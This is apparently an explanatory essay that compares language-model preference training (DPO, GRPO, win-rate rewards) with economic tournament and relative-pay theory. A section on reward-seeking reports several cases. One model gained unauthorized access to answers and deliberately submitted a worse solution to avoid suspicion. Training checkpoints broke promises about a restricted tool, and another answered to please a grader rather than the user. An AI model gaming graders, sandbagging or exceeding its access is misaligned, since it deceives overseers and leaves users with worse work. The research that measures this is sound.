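At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it also falls when both responses become less likely, provided the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) reports that this often happens.

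In its basic form, DPO is not a tournament because the policy being trained never competes. It learns from comparisons made before training, possibly between other models' responses, and nobody judges what it writes during training. Zhang and Ranganath prove that improving DPO's loss does not guarantee a higher win rate.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO is equivalent to the reward-model method only if the reference policy is good enough to begin with. Suppose the reference policy gives a rejected response a log-probability 30 higher than the chosen one, the chosen response's true score is 2 higher, and β is 0.1. The ideal policy shifts the gap by 2/0.1 = 20, so it still favors the rejected response by 10. Yang and colleagues conclude that the methods have different objectives in such cases. But this policy is optimal under the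 reward-model objective, and with enough Bradley–Terry data, DPO's loss is lowest at the same gap. The example therefore seems to show a weakness that the drift penalty causes in both methods, not a difference between them. The methods can still differ in practice, where data are limited and training stops early.

### Group-relative policy optimization: the distance from the average

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, compares responses while training is under way. For each prompt, the developers sample a group of G responses and obtain a reward r_i for each. They then compute the response's advantage,

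A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes a response with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. The full objective, as *Range-GRPO* (2026) states it, is the average over all responses, and over the tokens (word fragments) within each, of

min(ρA_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − βD.

Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample. Clipping removes any gain from pushing this ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε in a single round. D is again a penalty for drift from a reference policy. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero.

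GRPO is relative performance evaluation, since a response's advantage depends on how the others in its group scored. One way to test whether it is also a tournament is to compare two groups of four responses that differ only in the best response's score, which is 8 in one group and 20 in the other.

| Rank | Score, group 1 | Advantage | Score, group 2 | Advantage | Advantage if the reward is the share of wins (both groups) |
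|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.34 | 20 | 1.70 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.45 | 6 | −0.28 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4 | −0.45 | 4 | −0.57 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 2 | −1.34 | 2 | −0.85 | −1.34 |

The two groups have the same ranking but different advantages. Training encourages the second-place response in the first group but discourages it in the second, because the winner's lead is larger. In a tournament with four prizes, each response would receive the same prize in both groups.

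Subtracting the group's average score is like paying each salesperson according to the gap between their sales and the team's average. By itself, it preserves the incentive of a piece rate, because a response's reward cannot be raised by changing the other responses' scores. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, confirm that without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO rewards the same thing as the reward-model method. The subtraction is meant to make the updates less noisy.

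Dividing by the standard deviation makes a one-point difference in reward change the advantage more on prompts where the responses score alike. It also makes the type of incentive scheme depend on the size of the group. With two responses, each score lies half the gap from the average, and the standard deviation is also half the gap, so Vojnovic and Yun find that the advantage is always +1 for the better response and −1 for the worse. Scores of 9 and 2 produce the same advantages as scores of 7.1 and 7.0. GRPO with groups of two is therefore a strict tournament with a prize spread of 2, even when an ordinary reward model supplies the scores. As the group grows, the mean and standard deviation approach those of the policy as a whole, and the scheme becomes a piece rate whose zero point and rate per point of reward vary by prompt.

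In mathematics and programming, the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. That resembles Lazear and Rosen's fixed standard, but GRPO makes a correct response's advantage depend on how many of the other responses are correct. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 12 are correct, the advantages are 0.58 and −1.73.

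Comparison can also enter earlier, when the judge assigns the scores. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge for machine translation that reads all the candidates together, writes an analysis, ranks them, and then gives scores that agree with the ranking. These scores are meaningful only within their group, but GRPO still uses their size, as it does with the scores in NVIDIA's recipe for Nemotron 3 Nano. If the update depends on the size of the scores, the reward is not a tournament, even when the judge compares responses to assign them.

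### Win rates: a tournament within one policy

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a method that is a tournament in the strict sense. They sample several attempts from the current policy, have a judge compare them, and set each attempt's reward to the proportion of comparisons it wins, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. Their experiments used simulated robots and small choice problems rather than language models.

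Developers can add this to methods they already use, because only the reward changes. One experiment in *Pref-GRPO* (2025), which trains image generators, changes how images are rewarded but not how they are scored. It takes the scores from an existing reward model, compares every pair of images in a group by score, and uses each image's share of wins as the reward. This replaces a relative piece rate with a tournament and changes nothing else.

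If the judge makes no errors, a response's reward, which is its share of wins, equals in expectation its percentile among the policy's responses to the same prompt. Let F(s) be the fraction of those responses that score below s, and assume that exact ties do not occur. A response y beats another response exactly when the other scores lower, so it beats a random sample from the policy with probability F(r(y)). Each of its G − 1 rivals is such a sample, so its expected share of wins is also F(r(y)).

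The reward in any one group is only an estimate of that percentile. In a group of 16, a response at the 90th percentile wins an average of 13.5 of its 15 comparisons, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The prizes within the group are evenly spaced from 0 for last place to 1 for first, so each step up the ranking is worth 1/15. Golf tournaments, by contrast, put most of the money near the top.

Matrenok and colleagues prove that when a fixed policy's responses are ranked among themselves, their percentiles are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the underlying scores. A policy that competes with itself therefore has an average reward of one half however much it improves, just as two equally matched workers each win half the time. Developers cannot use this reward to track progress.

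Matrenok and colleagues use a different percentile. They rank each training response against outputs from a fixed reference policy. This also discards the margin by which one response beats another, but it is closer to a graded standard than to a contest, because one response can do better without any other doing worse. If every response from a policy beats at least 95 percent of the reference outputs, each gets a reward between 0.95 and 1, so further improvement can add at most 0.05.

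Real judges make errors. With a Bradley–Terry judge, the expected reward for y is the average of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) over the policy's other responses y′. When the gaps in quality are small compared with the judge's noise, σ(x) is close to 1/2 + x/4, where the 1/4 is again g(0). The expected reward is then about one half plus a quarter of the difference between r(y) and the average r(y′), which makes it a relative piece rate. The difference in expected reward between a tournament and a relative piece rate therefore largely disappears when the judge is very noisy and is greatest when the judge is very accurate.

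A reward can also reflect the margin between responses if it averages something other than wins. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that its method, in the simplest case, is GRPO with each response's average preference score against the other samples as the reward. If those scores are log-odds, as in the model by Zhang and colleagues, and the Bradley–Terry model holds, each score equals r_i − r_j. Their average is then proportional to the difference between r_i and the group mean, so the result is ordinary GRPO on absolute scores.

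### Why the opponent has to stand still

Lazear and Rosen's workers take the rival's effort as given, and training on win rates relies on the same assumption. Calandriello and colleagues write the update as the gradient of

p(Y beats Y′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

averaged over responses Y from the policy and Y′ from a copy of it, where τ plays the role of β. The gradient counts the effect of changing the policy that produces Y, but treats the copy that produces Y′ as fixed. After the update, the opponent moves up to match.

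Suppose a policy can give only two answers to a prompt, a good one with probability q and a bad one otherwise. The judge always recognizes the good answer and counts identical answers as half a win each. Against an opponent that gives the good answer with probability q′, the policy's win rate is

1/2 + (q − q′)/2.

Each percentage point added to q raises the win rate by half a point if q′ stays fixed. If q′ rose with q, the win rate would stay at one half and better answers would bring no gain.

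Suppose the reference policy gives each answer half the time. The marginal cost of raising q is then τ log(q/(1 − q)), and training converges where this equals the marginal gain of 1/2, which gives q = 0.73 at τ = 0.5. This condition is the counterpart of C′(μ) = (W1 − W2) × g(0), and it does not depend on how much better the good answer is than the bad one. With a reward model instead of the contest, the marginal gain is the difference between the two answers' scores. At the same τ, a difference of 0.2 gives q = 0.60 and a difference of 3 gives q = 0.998.

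More generally, training comes to rest at a policy that satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(p(y beats π)/τ).

The policy appears on both sides, so it is the best reply to itself. Calandriello and colleagues show that it is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and are penalized for drift. Swamy and colleagues prove that developers need only one model to find such an equilibrium in a preference game, because the contest is symmetric and two copies that start out identical would receive identical updates.

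The equilibrium exists even when preferences form a cycle, which is where tournaments and reward models differ most. Swamy and colleagues pooled three groups of judges whose preferences were consistent within each group but formed a cycle when combined. Training on win rates reached the equilibrium, a mixture of the three options, almost exactly. Training on a reward model typically settled on one option, even though another option beat it.

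A method can also change category when its data change. Identity preference optimization (IPO) resembles DPO, but its loss pulls every gap between the chosen and the rejected response toward the same target, while DPO's rewards an ever larger gap. With recorded comparisons, IPO amounts to a contest against the fixed policy that produced the data. Calandriello and colleagues prove that if developers instead draw fresh pairs from the current policy and have them judged, the expected update is identical to that of a policy competing with itself. Fresh pairs do not turn DPO into a tournament, because under the Bradley–Terry model the solution to the reward-model objective remains a resting point.

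### Matching the parts

Training on win rates is the closest match to Lazear and Rosen's model, but some parts of the model carry over better than others.

| Economic model | Training on win rates | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The developers, who choose the prompts, the judge and the reward | Good, as far as the judge's choices reflect what the developers want |
| Contestant | A sampled response, or the policy behind it | Loose: the response wins or loses, but only the policy changes |
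| Effort | A shift in the policy's probabilities toward better responses | Loose: an algorithm makes the shift, and developers can inspect it |
| Prize | The share of wins, which determines the size and direction of the update | Good as arithmetic, loose as a motive |
| Cost of effort | The penalty for drifting from the reference policy | Loose |
| Noise | Randomness in sampling, plus the judge's errors | Partial: the policy itself determines the randomness in sampling |
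| Rival's effort, taken as given | Other samples from the policy, whose probabilities the update treats as fixed | Good |
| Option not to take part | None | No counterpart |

The prize is arithmetically similar to a firm's prizes because only differences count. Adding a constant to every reward in a group leaves every advantage unchanged. Unlike a worker, however, a policy cannot decline to enter if the prizes are too low.

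The drift penalty takes the place of effort cost in the algebra, since it is lowest at the starting point and rises ever more steeply away from it. But effort cost reflects the difficulty of good work, while the penalty applies to any change, including a change for the worse. In the example with two answers, moving from 50 to 90 percent good answers produces a divergence of 0.37, and so does moving from 50 to 90 percent bad ones.

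Workers also have their own cost function, and the firm can choose only the prizes. Developers choose both the rewards and β, and halving β has the same effect on the solution as doubling the prize spread. They can also set β to zero, in which case the ideal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, as Raheja and Pochhi note for the reward-model objective. If anything in training resembles the cost of work, it is probably the computation used for long reasoning, which enters the reward only if developers add a penalty for length, as NVIDIA did.

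A manager cannot see a worker's effort, but developers can read every response and inspect every parameter. They lack a cheap and reliable way to tell how good a response is, so what is hidden from them is closer to the quality of the output than to the action that produced it.

The noise also differs from that in Lazear and Rosen's model, where workers cannot choose how much luck affects them. A training update can change how varied a policy's responses are as well as their average quality, so the policy can learn to take risks.

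## Does a language model respond to prizes as a worker does?

The workers in Lazear and Rosen's model know both prizes before they start, and they exert effort because they can foresee how it will change their chances of winning. Training on comparisons doesn't require foresight, since the algorithm makes winning responses more likely. A policy could be trained this way without representing the prizes and still behave as though it had competed for them.

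### Reward as selection

Alex Turner argued for this view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. If developers reward an agent for eating pizza, a reward optimizer would skip the pizza whenever it could get the reward anyway. Turner doesn't expect training to produce agents like this, because training uses reward to update the network's parameters, which strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Those computations may have been about pizza rather than reward. *Physics of RL*, a later essay, describes the extreme case of a model that memorizes a good action for every situation in training and never represents reward.

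*When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a forum question prompted by Turner's essay, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner later added a note limiting the essay's argument to policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. GRPO is also a policy-gradient method, so the argument still applies to much of the training that uses comparisons.

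A small example shows how selection can stand in for choice. Suppose a policy answers questions in two styles, one that checks the answer before giving it and one that does not. Checked answers beat unchecked ones 70 percent of the time, two answers in the same style are evenly matched, and neither style costs anything. If the policy checks a share q of its answers, then against a random sample from the policy

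- a checked answer wins with probability 0.7 − 0.2q, and
- an unchecked answer wins with probability 0.5 − 0.2q.

Checking adds 20 percentage points whatever the value of q, so a contestant who wanted the prize would always check.

Now suppose that nobody chooses anything, and that after each round the algorithm multiplies each style's share by its win rate and rescales the shares to add up to one. Since the average win rate is one half, the new share of checked answers is q × (1.4 − 0.4q). Biologists call this kind of rule replicator dynamics and use it to describe how successful types spread through a population. Real training algorithms take steps of a different size and often include a drift penalty, but they change the shares in the same direction.

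| Share of checked answers at the start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 15 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 85% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 24% | 69% | 96% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Selection reaches the style that the prize-seeking contestant would have picked immediately, provided the policy already uses it some of the time. A worker can think of a new method and adopt it because they expect it to win, but a policy has to produce the method before the judge can reward it. With 2,048 responses per training step, as in NVIDIA's recipe, a style with a probability of one in a million would turn up about once in 490 steps. An update may also make a related, unsampled style more likely, because it changes parameters that all responses share, but the result still depends heavily on the starting model. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects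 on RL dynamics* studies this dependence and describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics as one of its main themes.

### Which predictions need foresight

Selection alone is enough for the economic predictions about noise, shared flaws and risk to hold. If the judge makes more errors, the win rates of the two styles move closer together and each round changes the policy less. If checked and unchecked answers both cite the same invented source, the flaw gives neither style an advantage, so selection cannot remove it. If only the best of many responses earns a reward, a style with erratic results can win more often than a steadier one of the same average quality. The erratic style will then spread whether or not the model has a preference for risk.

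If every answer is unchecked, each wins half the time, as it would if every answer were checked. But the first checked answer would win 70 percent of its comparisons, and selection would make checking more common. Colluding workers hold back because they save effort and expect the others to do the same. A policy could collude deliberately only if it represented the contest, predicted what the other samples would do, and had some reason to prefer the easier answer.

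A model could also hold back on its own, for instance to avoid scrutiny or to keep training from changing it. To do so, it would have to consider what happens after its response. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a solution it had deliberately made worse. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

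### Models that aim at the reward

That example fits a different reading of training, in which a model learns what its judge rewards and then aims at it, much as a worker aims at a prize. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. Such a model may pursue the judge's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward in the current episode is only one of several similar things a model might pursue. A model that cares only about that reward has no reason to hold back, since holding back gives up reward now for a later benefit.

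A model's behavior in training usually can't show which reading is right. When the judge rewards what the developers intended, a model that follows the judge acts the same as one that follows the developers. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the judge (the "grader" in their paper) and checked whether the models behaved differently.

They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that favors list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the Python programming language, and users who favor ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The documents covered only what each party preferred and never showed a model acting on it, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. The measure is then

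grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader favors them and users favor loops) − (share of comprehensions when the grader favors loops and users favor comprehensions).

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows users has a negative gap. The documents need to describe the grader and users as having opposing preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users share it. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model may then recognize that it is being tested. In one case where the prompt did state them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognized the test and submitted the code that users would prefer.

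To check the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please one known party. On a set of short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed which party each version had been trained to please.

They then applied the method to checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. In a separate test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it could not complete its task without it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

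| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task, OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, OpenAI's leadership wants the task completed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87 percent is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents. The large effect therefore came from the other condition, in which the model mostly kept its promises once it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An honest answer from such a model is weak evidence that it would be honest without a grader.

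*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same researchers' summary of the study, describes a user asking a late checkpoint for a random odd number. Stray metadata in the prompt showed that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Turner defines a reward optimizer by this choice, but the researchers acknowledge that they cherry-picked their transcripts.

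The experiments with invented documents are stronger evidence because they change the belief and measure the result. However, some difference between the sets of documents could have favored one party, and on some tasks the models rarely recalled what they had learned. The size of the trend also varied between evaluations. None of the documents concerned rival responses, so the study shows that models respond to a judge's preferences, but not that they plan around the other contestants, which deliberate collusion would require.

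Not all reinforcement learning seems to have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks.

### When selection might favor reward-seeking

The variety of training tasks may help explain why some models become reward-seeking and others don't. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that variety is one such pressure, with more diverse training making reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

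Suppose a developer can run 10,000 updates. If they all go to one task, a trick that works only on that task can be reinforced 10,000 times. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 tasks, each task's own trick can be reinforced only 100 times. A habit of working out what the grader rewards could still be reinforced by all 10,000 updates, as long as the reinforcement carries over from one task to the others.

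The essay models a similar race. Let p be the probability that a model reasons about reward on a task, s its average reward when it does, and l its average reward when it does not. Its expected reward is then

p × s + (1 − p) × l.

If s is greater than l, selection raises p. But l also rises as the model learns the task directly, and once l catches up, reasoning about reward no longer has an advantage. Reward-seeking therefore wins if it spreads before the task-specific skills catch up. In simulations where reward-seeking helps at first and carries over between tasks at least as well as those skills do, *Physics of RL* finds that a greater variety of tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to win, and that more variety is needed when reward-seeking starts out rarer.

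The essay warns against taking the details of this model seriously. The model treats reward-seeking as a single quantity that each response either has or lacks. A reader of the essay also points out that arithmetic probably generalizes well without being reward-seeking. Variety should favor many kinds of general strategies, most of which developers would welcome.

If this account is right, the two readings of training are compatible. Selection can produce a model that aims at the reward, just as it can produce one that checks its answers. The economic predictions that assume foresight would apply only to the model that aims at the reward.

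### The cost of noise

Firms have to account for workers who dislike risk, but a policy has no income to protect and cannot decline a gamble. When an update is proportional to the reward, a guaranteed reward of 1 has the same average effect as a coin toss between 0 and 2. Lazear and Rosen's assumption that contestants are risk-neutral therefore fits a policy fairly well, though it is unrealistic for most people.

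Noise instead makes learning slower. If a less accurate judge prefers checked answers to unchecked ones only 55 percent of the time instead of 70, raising the share of checked answers from 10 to 85 percent under the selection rule above takes about 39 rounds instead of 10. This assumes enough samples in each round for luck to average out. With fewer samples, luck can also hide which style is better. A win rate of 70 percent is two standard errors above one half after 25 comparisons, while a win rate of 55 percent needs 400. Developers therefore need more judging and computation when feedback is noisy, whereas a firm would have to pay its workers to bear the added risk.

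Slow learning is a disadvantage in evolution too. A lineage that is still adapting has lower average fitness than one that is already adapted. In *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) treat natural selection as a learning process and measure this shortfall as regret, a term from learning theory. A policy likewise gives worse answers until training has selected the better style.

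Developers can respond to noise by taking smaller steps or sampling more responses, much as a firm might narrow the prize spread. But a risk-averse worker exerts less effort for as long as the noise lasts, whereas a policy with enough samples should eventually reach the same point as it would without noise, if the noise leaves the average difference in reward unchanged.

A drift penalty changes this when the judge's errors reduce the difference in win rates. Suppose the reference policy checks half its answers and τ, the weight on the penalty, is 0.1. Training on the accurate judge then settles at a policy that checks 88 percent of its answers, while training on the less accurate judge settles at 62 percent. Developers can get back to 88 percent by reducing τ to 0.025, much as a firm restores effort by widening the prize spread. Unlike workers, the policy doesn't need compensation for the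 larger gamble. But the lower penalty also restrains the policy less when the judge's errors happen to favor the wrong style. A run of such errors can then make the better style so rare that it hardly ever appears in a comparison again.

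## When does comparing remove noise, and when does it add noise?

Comparing contestants makes their rewards less noisy if most of the noise is common to all of them, and noisier if most of it is individual.

### The variance rule

Suppose a salesperson's measured result is x = e + η + ε, where e is effort, η is common noise, such as a recession that hits every territory equally, and ε is individual noise. If the firm pays for one person's result, the noise in that result has variance σ_η² + σ_ε². If it pays for the difference between two people's results, η cancels, but both people's individual noise remains, so the variance is 2σ_ε².

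Comparing two people therefore helps only when the common variance exceeds the individual variance, or equivalently when the correlation between their results exceeds one half. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, describe a tournament as a test against a random standard, the opponent's output. This standard helps when it moves with the contestant's own luck and otherwise adds noise.

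The firm can also subtract only part of the rival's result. With a weight of w on the rival, the variance is

(1 − w)²σ_η² + (1 + w²)σ_ε²,

which is smallest at w = σ_η²/(σ_η² + σ_ε²). This weight is the correlation between the two results. The table works out the variance of several measures when the individual variance is 1.

| Measure that determines pay | Variance if the common variance is 4 | Variance if there is no common noise |
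|---|---|---|
| Own result | 5 | 1 |
| Own result minus the rival's | 2 | 2 |
| Own result minus 0.8 times the rival's | 1.8 | 1.64 |
| Own result minus the average of seven others | 1.14 | 1.14 |

All four measures rise by one unit when the worker's own result rises by one unit, so they give the same incentive and differ only in noise. The average of seven colleagues is a much better standard than a single rival because most of the colleagues' individual luck cancels out. Comparing the worker with that average removes more than three quarters of the variance when there is common noise and adds a little when there is none.

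The best weight on a rival's result is 0.8 in the first column and zero in the second, so a firm that knows the correlation can always choose a weight that doesn't make pay noisier. It can't choose the weight in a tournament, where the rival's result always counts in full.

### Tournaments against individual contracts

Lazear and Rosen compare tournaments with piece rates that pay the same amount for every unit. Green and Stokey let the individual contract pay any amount for any level of output, and ask when the best tournament still beats it. In their model, the firm is risk-neutral and the workers are identical and risk-averse. Each worker's output is the sum of a common shock and a personal part that depends on effort and luck.

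If there is no common shock, the individual contract is better. Green and Stokey prove this by replacing any tournament with a contract that pays a sure amount for each level of output. The worker values that amount exactly as much as the gamble over prizes that the same output would have brought in the tournament. The worker therefore has the same incentive to exert effort, but a risk-averse worker will accept less money on average because the gamble is gone.

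For example, suppose a worker's utility is the square root of income, the prizes are $10,000 and $2,500, and a certain level of output beats the rival 70 percent of the time. The tournament pays a worker with that output $7,750 on average. The worker's expected utility is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85, the same as from a sure payment of $7,225. Paying the sure amount instead saves the firm $525 on this worker without weakening the incentive.

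If the common shock varies widely enough, the tournament is better than individual contracts, even with only two workers. The shock shifts everyone's output equally and leaves the ranking unchanged, so it affects neither the workers' effort nor the firm's profit from the tournament. Under an individual contract, when regional sales swing by millions for reasons outside a salesperson's control, working harder barely changes the chance of reaching any particular figure. Green and Stokey assume a limit to how much utility money can provide, so no bonus is large enough to make up for this, and the best individual contract ends up as a flat wage that produces no effort.

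When the group is large, the tournament does almost as well as the best contract for a firm that can observe the shock. Among 1,000 workers who make the same effort, someone whose personal part is at the 70th percentile will almost certainly rank between the 67th and 73rd percentiles. The firm can therefore infer the personal part almost exactly from rank, and give each rank the pay it would have given for the corresponding personal part. The proof approximates the best contract with a staircase of fixed payments, then reproduces those payments with prizes.

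Green and Stokey also point out that a firm can design the best tournament without knowing how large the common shocks are or what its workers have learned about them. This makes a tournament attractive in a changing environment, where past data on recessions may be a poor guide.

A tournament can still be a wasteful way to compare people. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, a survey of the theory, study workers who don't mind risk but whom the firm cannot fine. Such workers collect more than their effort costs them, and the firm wants to keep this surplus small. Suppose each of two workers either succeeds or fails, and effort raises the chance of success from 30 to 60 percent. The formulas in the survey then give these surpluses, as multiples of the cost of effort:

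| Scheme | Independent results | Correlation of 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for succeeding | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bonus for succeeding while the other fails | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Tournament, with a coin toss for ties | 2.33 | 2.33 |

The correlation does not appear in the tournament's formula because ranking removes common luck. But the tournament also awards a prize by coin toss whenever both workers succeed or both fail, and the result of the toss is little evidence of who worked. In this example, the tournament beats the simple bonus only if the manager would mistake a joint failure for a joint success more than about 61 percent of the time.

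Fleckinger and colleagues also show that, if neither worker's effort affects the other's result, the best pay scheme depends on the correlation between the workers' luck. Relative pay is best when the correlation is positive, and individual pay is enough when it is zero. When it is negative, the firm should reward the workers for succeeding together.

### The average of the peers

Green and Stokey's large tournament loses almost no information about the shock. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström found that the group's average result can work as a measure even when the group is small. Under suitable assumptions, including normally distributed noise, the average is a sufficient statistic for the common shock, which means it contains everything that the group's results reveal about it. If two colleagues sell $90,000 and $110,000, the manager learns as much about the recession as if both had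 sold $100,000.

The firm can then base each person's pay on their own result and the average, and ignore the ranking. With other kinds of noise, the firm may need to know more than the average. If individual luck is occasionally extreme, one person's lucky result can distort the average, and the median may be a better guide. Nalebuff and Stiglitz note that the best scheme generally requires every agent's output, and that a sufficient statistic simplifies it where one exists.

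Holmström concluded that competition has no value in itself. If workers work separately and share no noise, one worker's results provide no information about another's effort, so the best contract bases each worker's pay only on that worker's own results.

In his Nobel lecture, Holmström argues that a salesperson's own sales already depend on things the salesperson can't control, and that a colleague's sales help to filter these out. He is answering the objection that relative pay seems to break accountants' rule that pay should depend only on what a person can control, since no salesperson controls a colleague's sales.

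### When the shock changes what effort can achieve

The variance rule assumes that a recession lowers everyone's sales by the same amount, however hard they work. But a recession may also make hard work pointless because customers have no money to spend. Magill and Quinzii (2006), in *Common shocks and relative compensation*, show that in such cases a worker's pay should sometimes rise when colleagues get better results.

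Their argument relies on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the worker made an effort divided by its probability if the worker did not. A good contract pays more for results with a higher ratio. Colleagues' results indicate whether times are good or bad, so how pay should respond to them depends on whether the ratio is higher in good times or in bad ones. The following example uses invented numbers. In one market, effort always adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a sale, while in the other it achieves much more in good times than in bad ones.

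| | Chance of a sale without and with effort | Likelihood ratio of a sale | Likelihood ratio of no sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady effect, bad times | 20%, 40% | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Steady effect, good times | 60%, 80% | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| Larger effect in good times: bad times | 20%, 25% | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| Larger effect in good times: good times | 30%, 70% | 2.33 | 0.43 |

In the steady market, a sale is better evidence of effort when times are bad, so the reward for a sale should fall as colleagues do better, as in ordinary relative pay. In the other market, a sale probably came from hard work if times are good but is mostly luck if they are bad, so the reward for a sale should rise as colleagues do better. In both markets, a failure looks worse in good times than in bad.

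Effort may instead matter most in bad times, such as when a manager has to get a firm through a crisis. The gap between pay for success and pay for failure should then be widest when few other firms are doing well. Magill and Quinzii prove more generally that pay for a given result should fall as colleagues' results improve, whatever the distribution of the shock, if and only if the likelihood ratio falls as the shock becomes more favorable.

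Holmström raises a related objection to removing all luck from pay. An oil company's executives can't control the price of oil, but they can choose how to respond to it. If the board filtered the price out of their pay completely, they would have less reason to take it into account when they invest.

### Do firms filter luck out of executive pay?

Chief executives' pay is an obvious test of the theory, because share prices are public and tend to rise and fall together. Yet Magill and Quinzii cite a 1999 survey in which only 20 percent of large US companies explicitly used relative criteria. Most relied heavily on stock options. Boards could have indexed these options to the market but did not, so executives gained from the general rise in share prices in the 1990s. Many economists took this as evidence that the pay was badly designed. Magill and Quinzii suggest that it may have been reasonable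 if executives can achieve more in an expanding economy.

Relative pay has since become more common. *Crushing the Competition* (Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen, 2025) examined more than 350,000 executive pay contracts at listed US companies and found that the number of firms with relative pay in force rose from fewer than 200 in 2006 to more than 550 in 2017. Studies of company filings therefore describe relative pay as standard among large firms, but studies of what executives receive find little connection between their pay and competitors' results.

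Bongioanni and colleagues reconcile the two by looking at how much relative pay the contracts contain. From 2006 to 2021, the contracts included about 650,000 absolute goals, such as a target for earnings per share, and only 77,000 relative ones. Among firms with relative pay in 2021, roughly 40 percent compared themselves only with a broad index such as the S&P 500. Another quarter did use named rivals, but tied less than 20 percent of the contracts' value to them.

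A broad index averages out other firms' individual luck, but subtracting it doesn't remove shocks that hit only one industry. Suppose the common variance of 4 in the earlier example is 2 from the whole market and 2 from the industry. A board that subtracts the index is left with a variance of about 3, compared with 1.14 if it subtracts the average of seven direct rivals.

Some recent evidence suggests that boards choose comparisons sensibly. In *Exposures to Common Shocks Along Supply Chains and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Wu, Ieong and Thomas (2025) find more relative pay in industries that are upstream or central in supply networks, and interpret this as boards filtering out the shocks that come with those positions. In ECGI's *There is value in collaboration* (2026), Cabezón, Hoberg and Neretin study trade associations, where firms work together on matters such as lobbying and technical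 standards. Each additional membership was associated with 17 percent less use of relative pay, and the decline was entirely in comparisons with fellow members. Executives earned less when peers outside their associations did well, as the filtering theory predicts, but more when fellow members did well. The researchers argue that penalizing an executive for a partner's success would discourage cooperation.

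Other findings fit the filtering theory less well. De Angelis and Grinstein (2019) find evidence that firms use relative pay to retain talented executives, by promising to reward those who prove more talented than their peers. *Long-Term Pay for Performance*, which added up what chief executives actually received over their whole time in office, found a link between pay and performance 2 to 10 times stronger than earlier studies had. But the link was asymmetric, and strong for those who outperformed their peers. A simple filter would not produce this asymmetry, because it would subtract the peers' result from every executive's.

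Firms filter out some common luck, but much less than they should under the additive model. This is weak evidence against the variance rule, because executives can affect their peers' results and the economy can change what executives can achieve. Both complications are less obvious when a judge scores separate responses to one prompt.

### Subtracting the group's average

A response that scores 6 out of 10 on a difficult proof may be better work than one that scores 8 on a request for a birthday message. The judge may also be unusually strict about proofs. Prompt difficulty and the judge's leniency raise or lower the scores of all responses to a prompt, so they are common noise. Individual noise includes the judge's errors about a single response.

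GRPO filters out the common part by subtracting the group's average reward, or group baseline. This reduces noise in the same way as Holmström's peer average, but it also has another property that matters for training.

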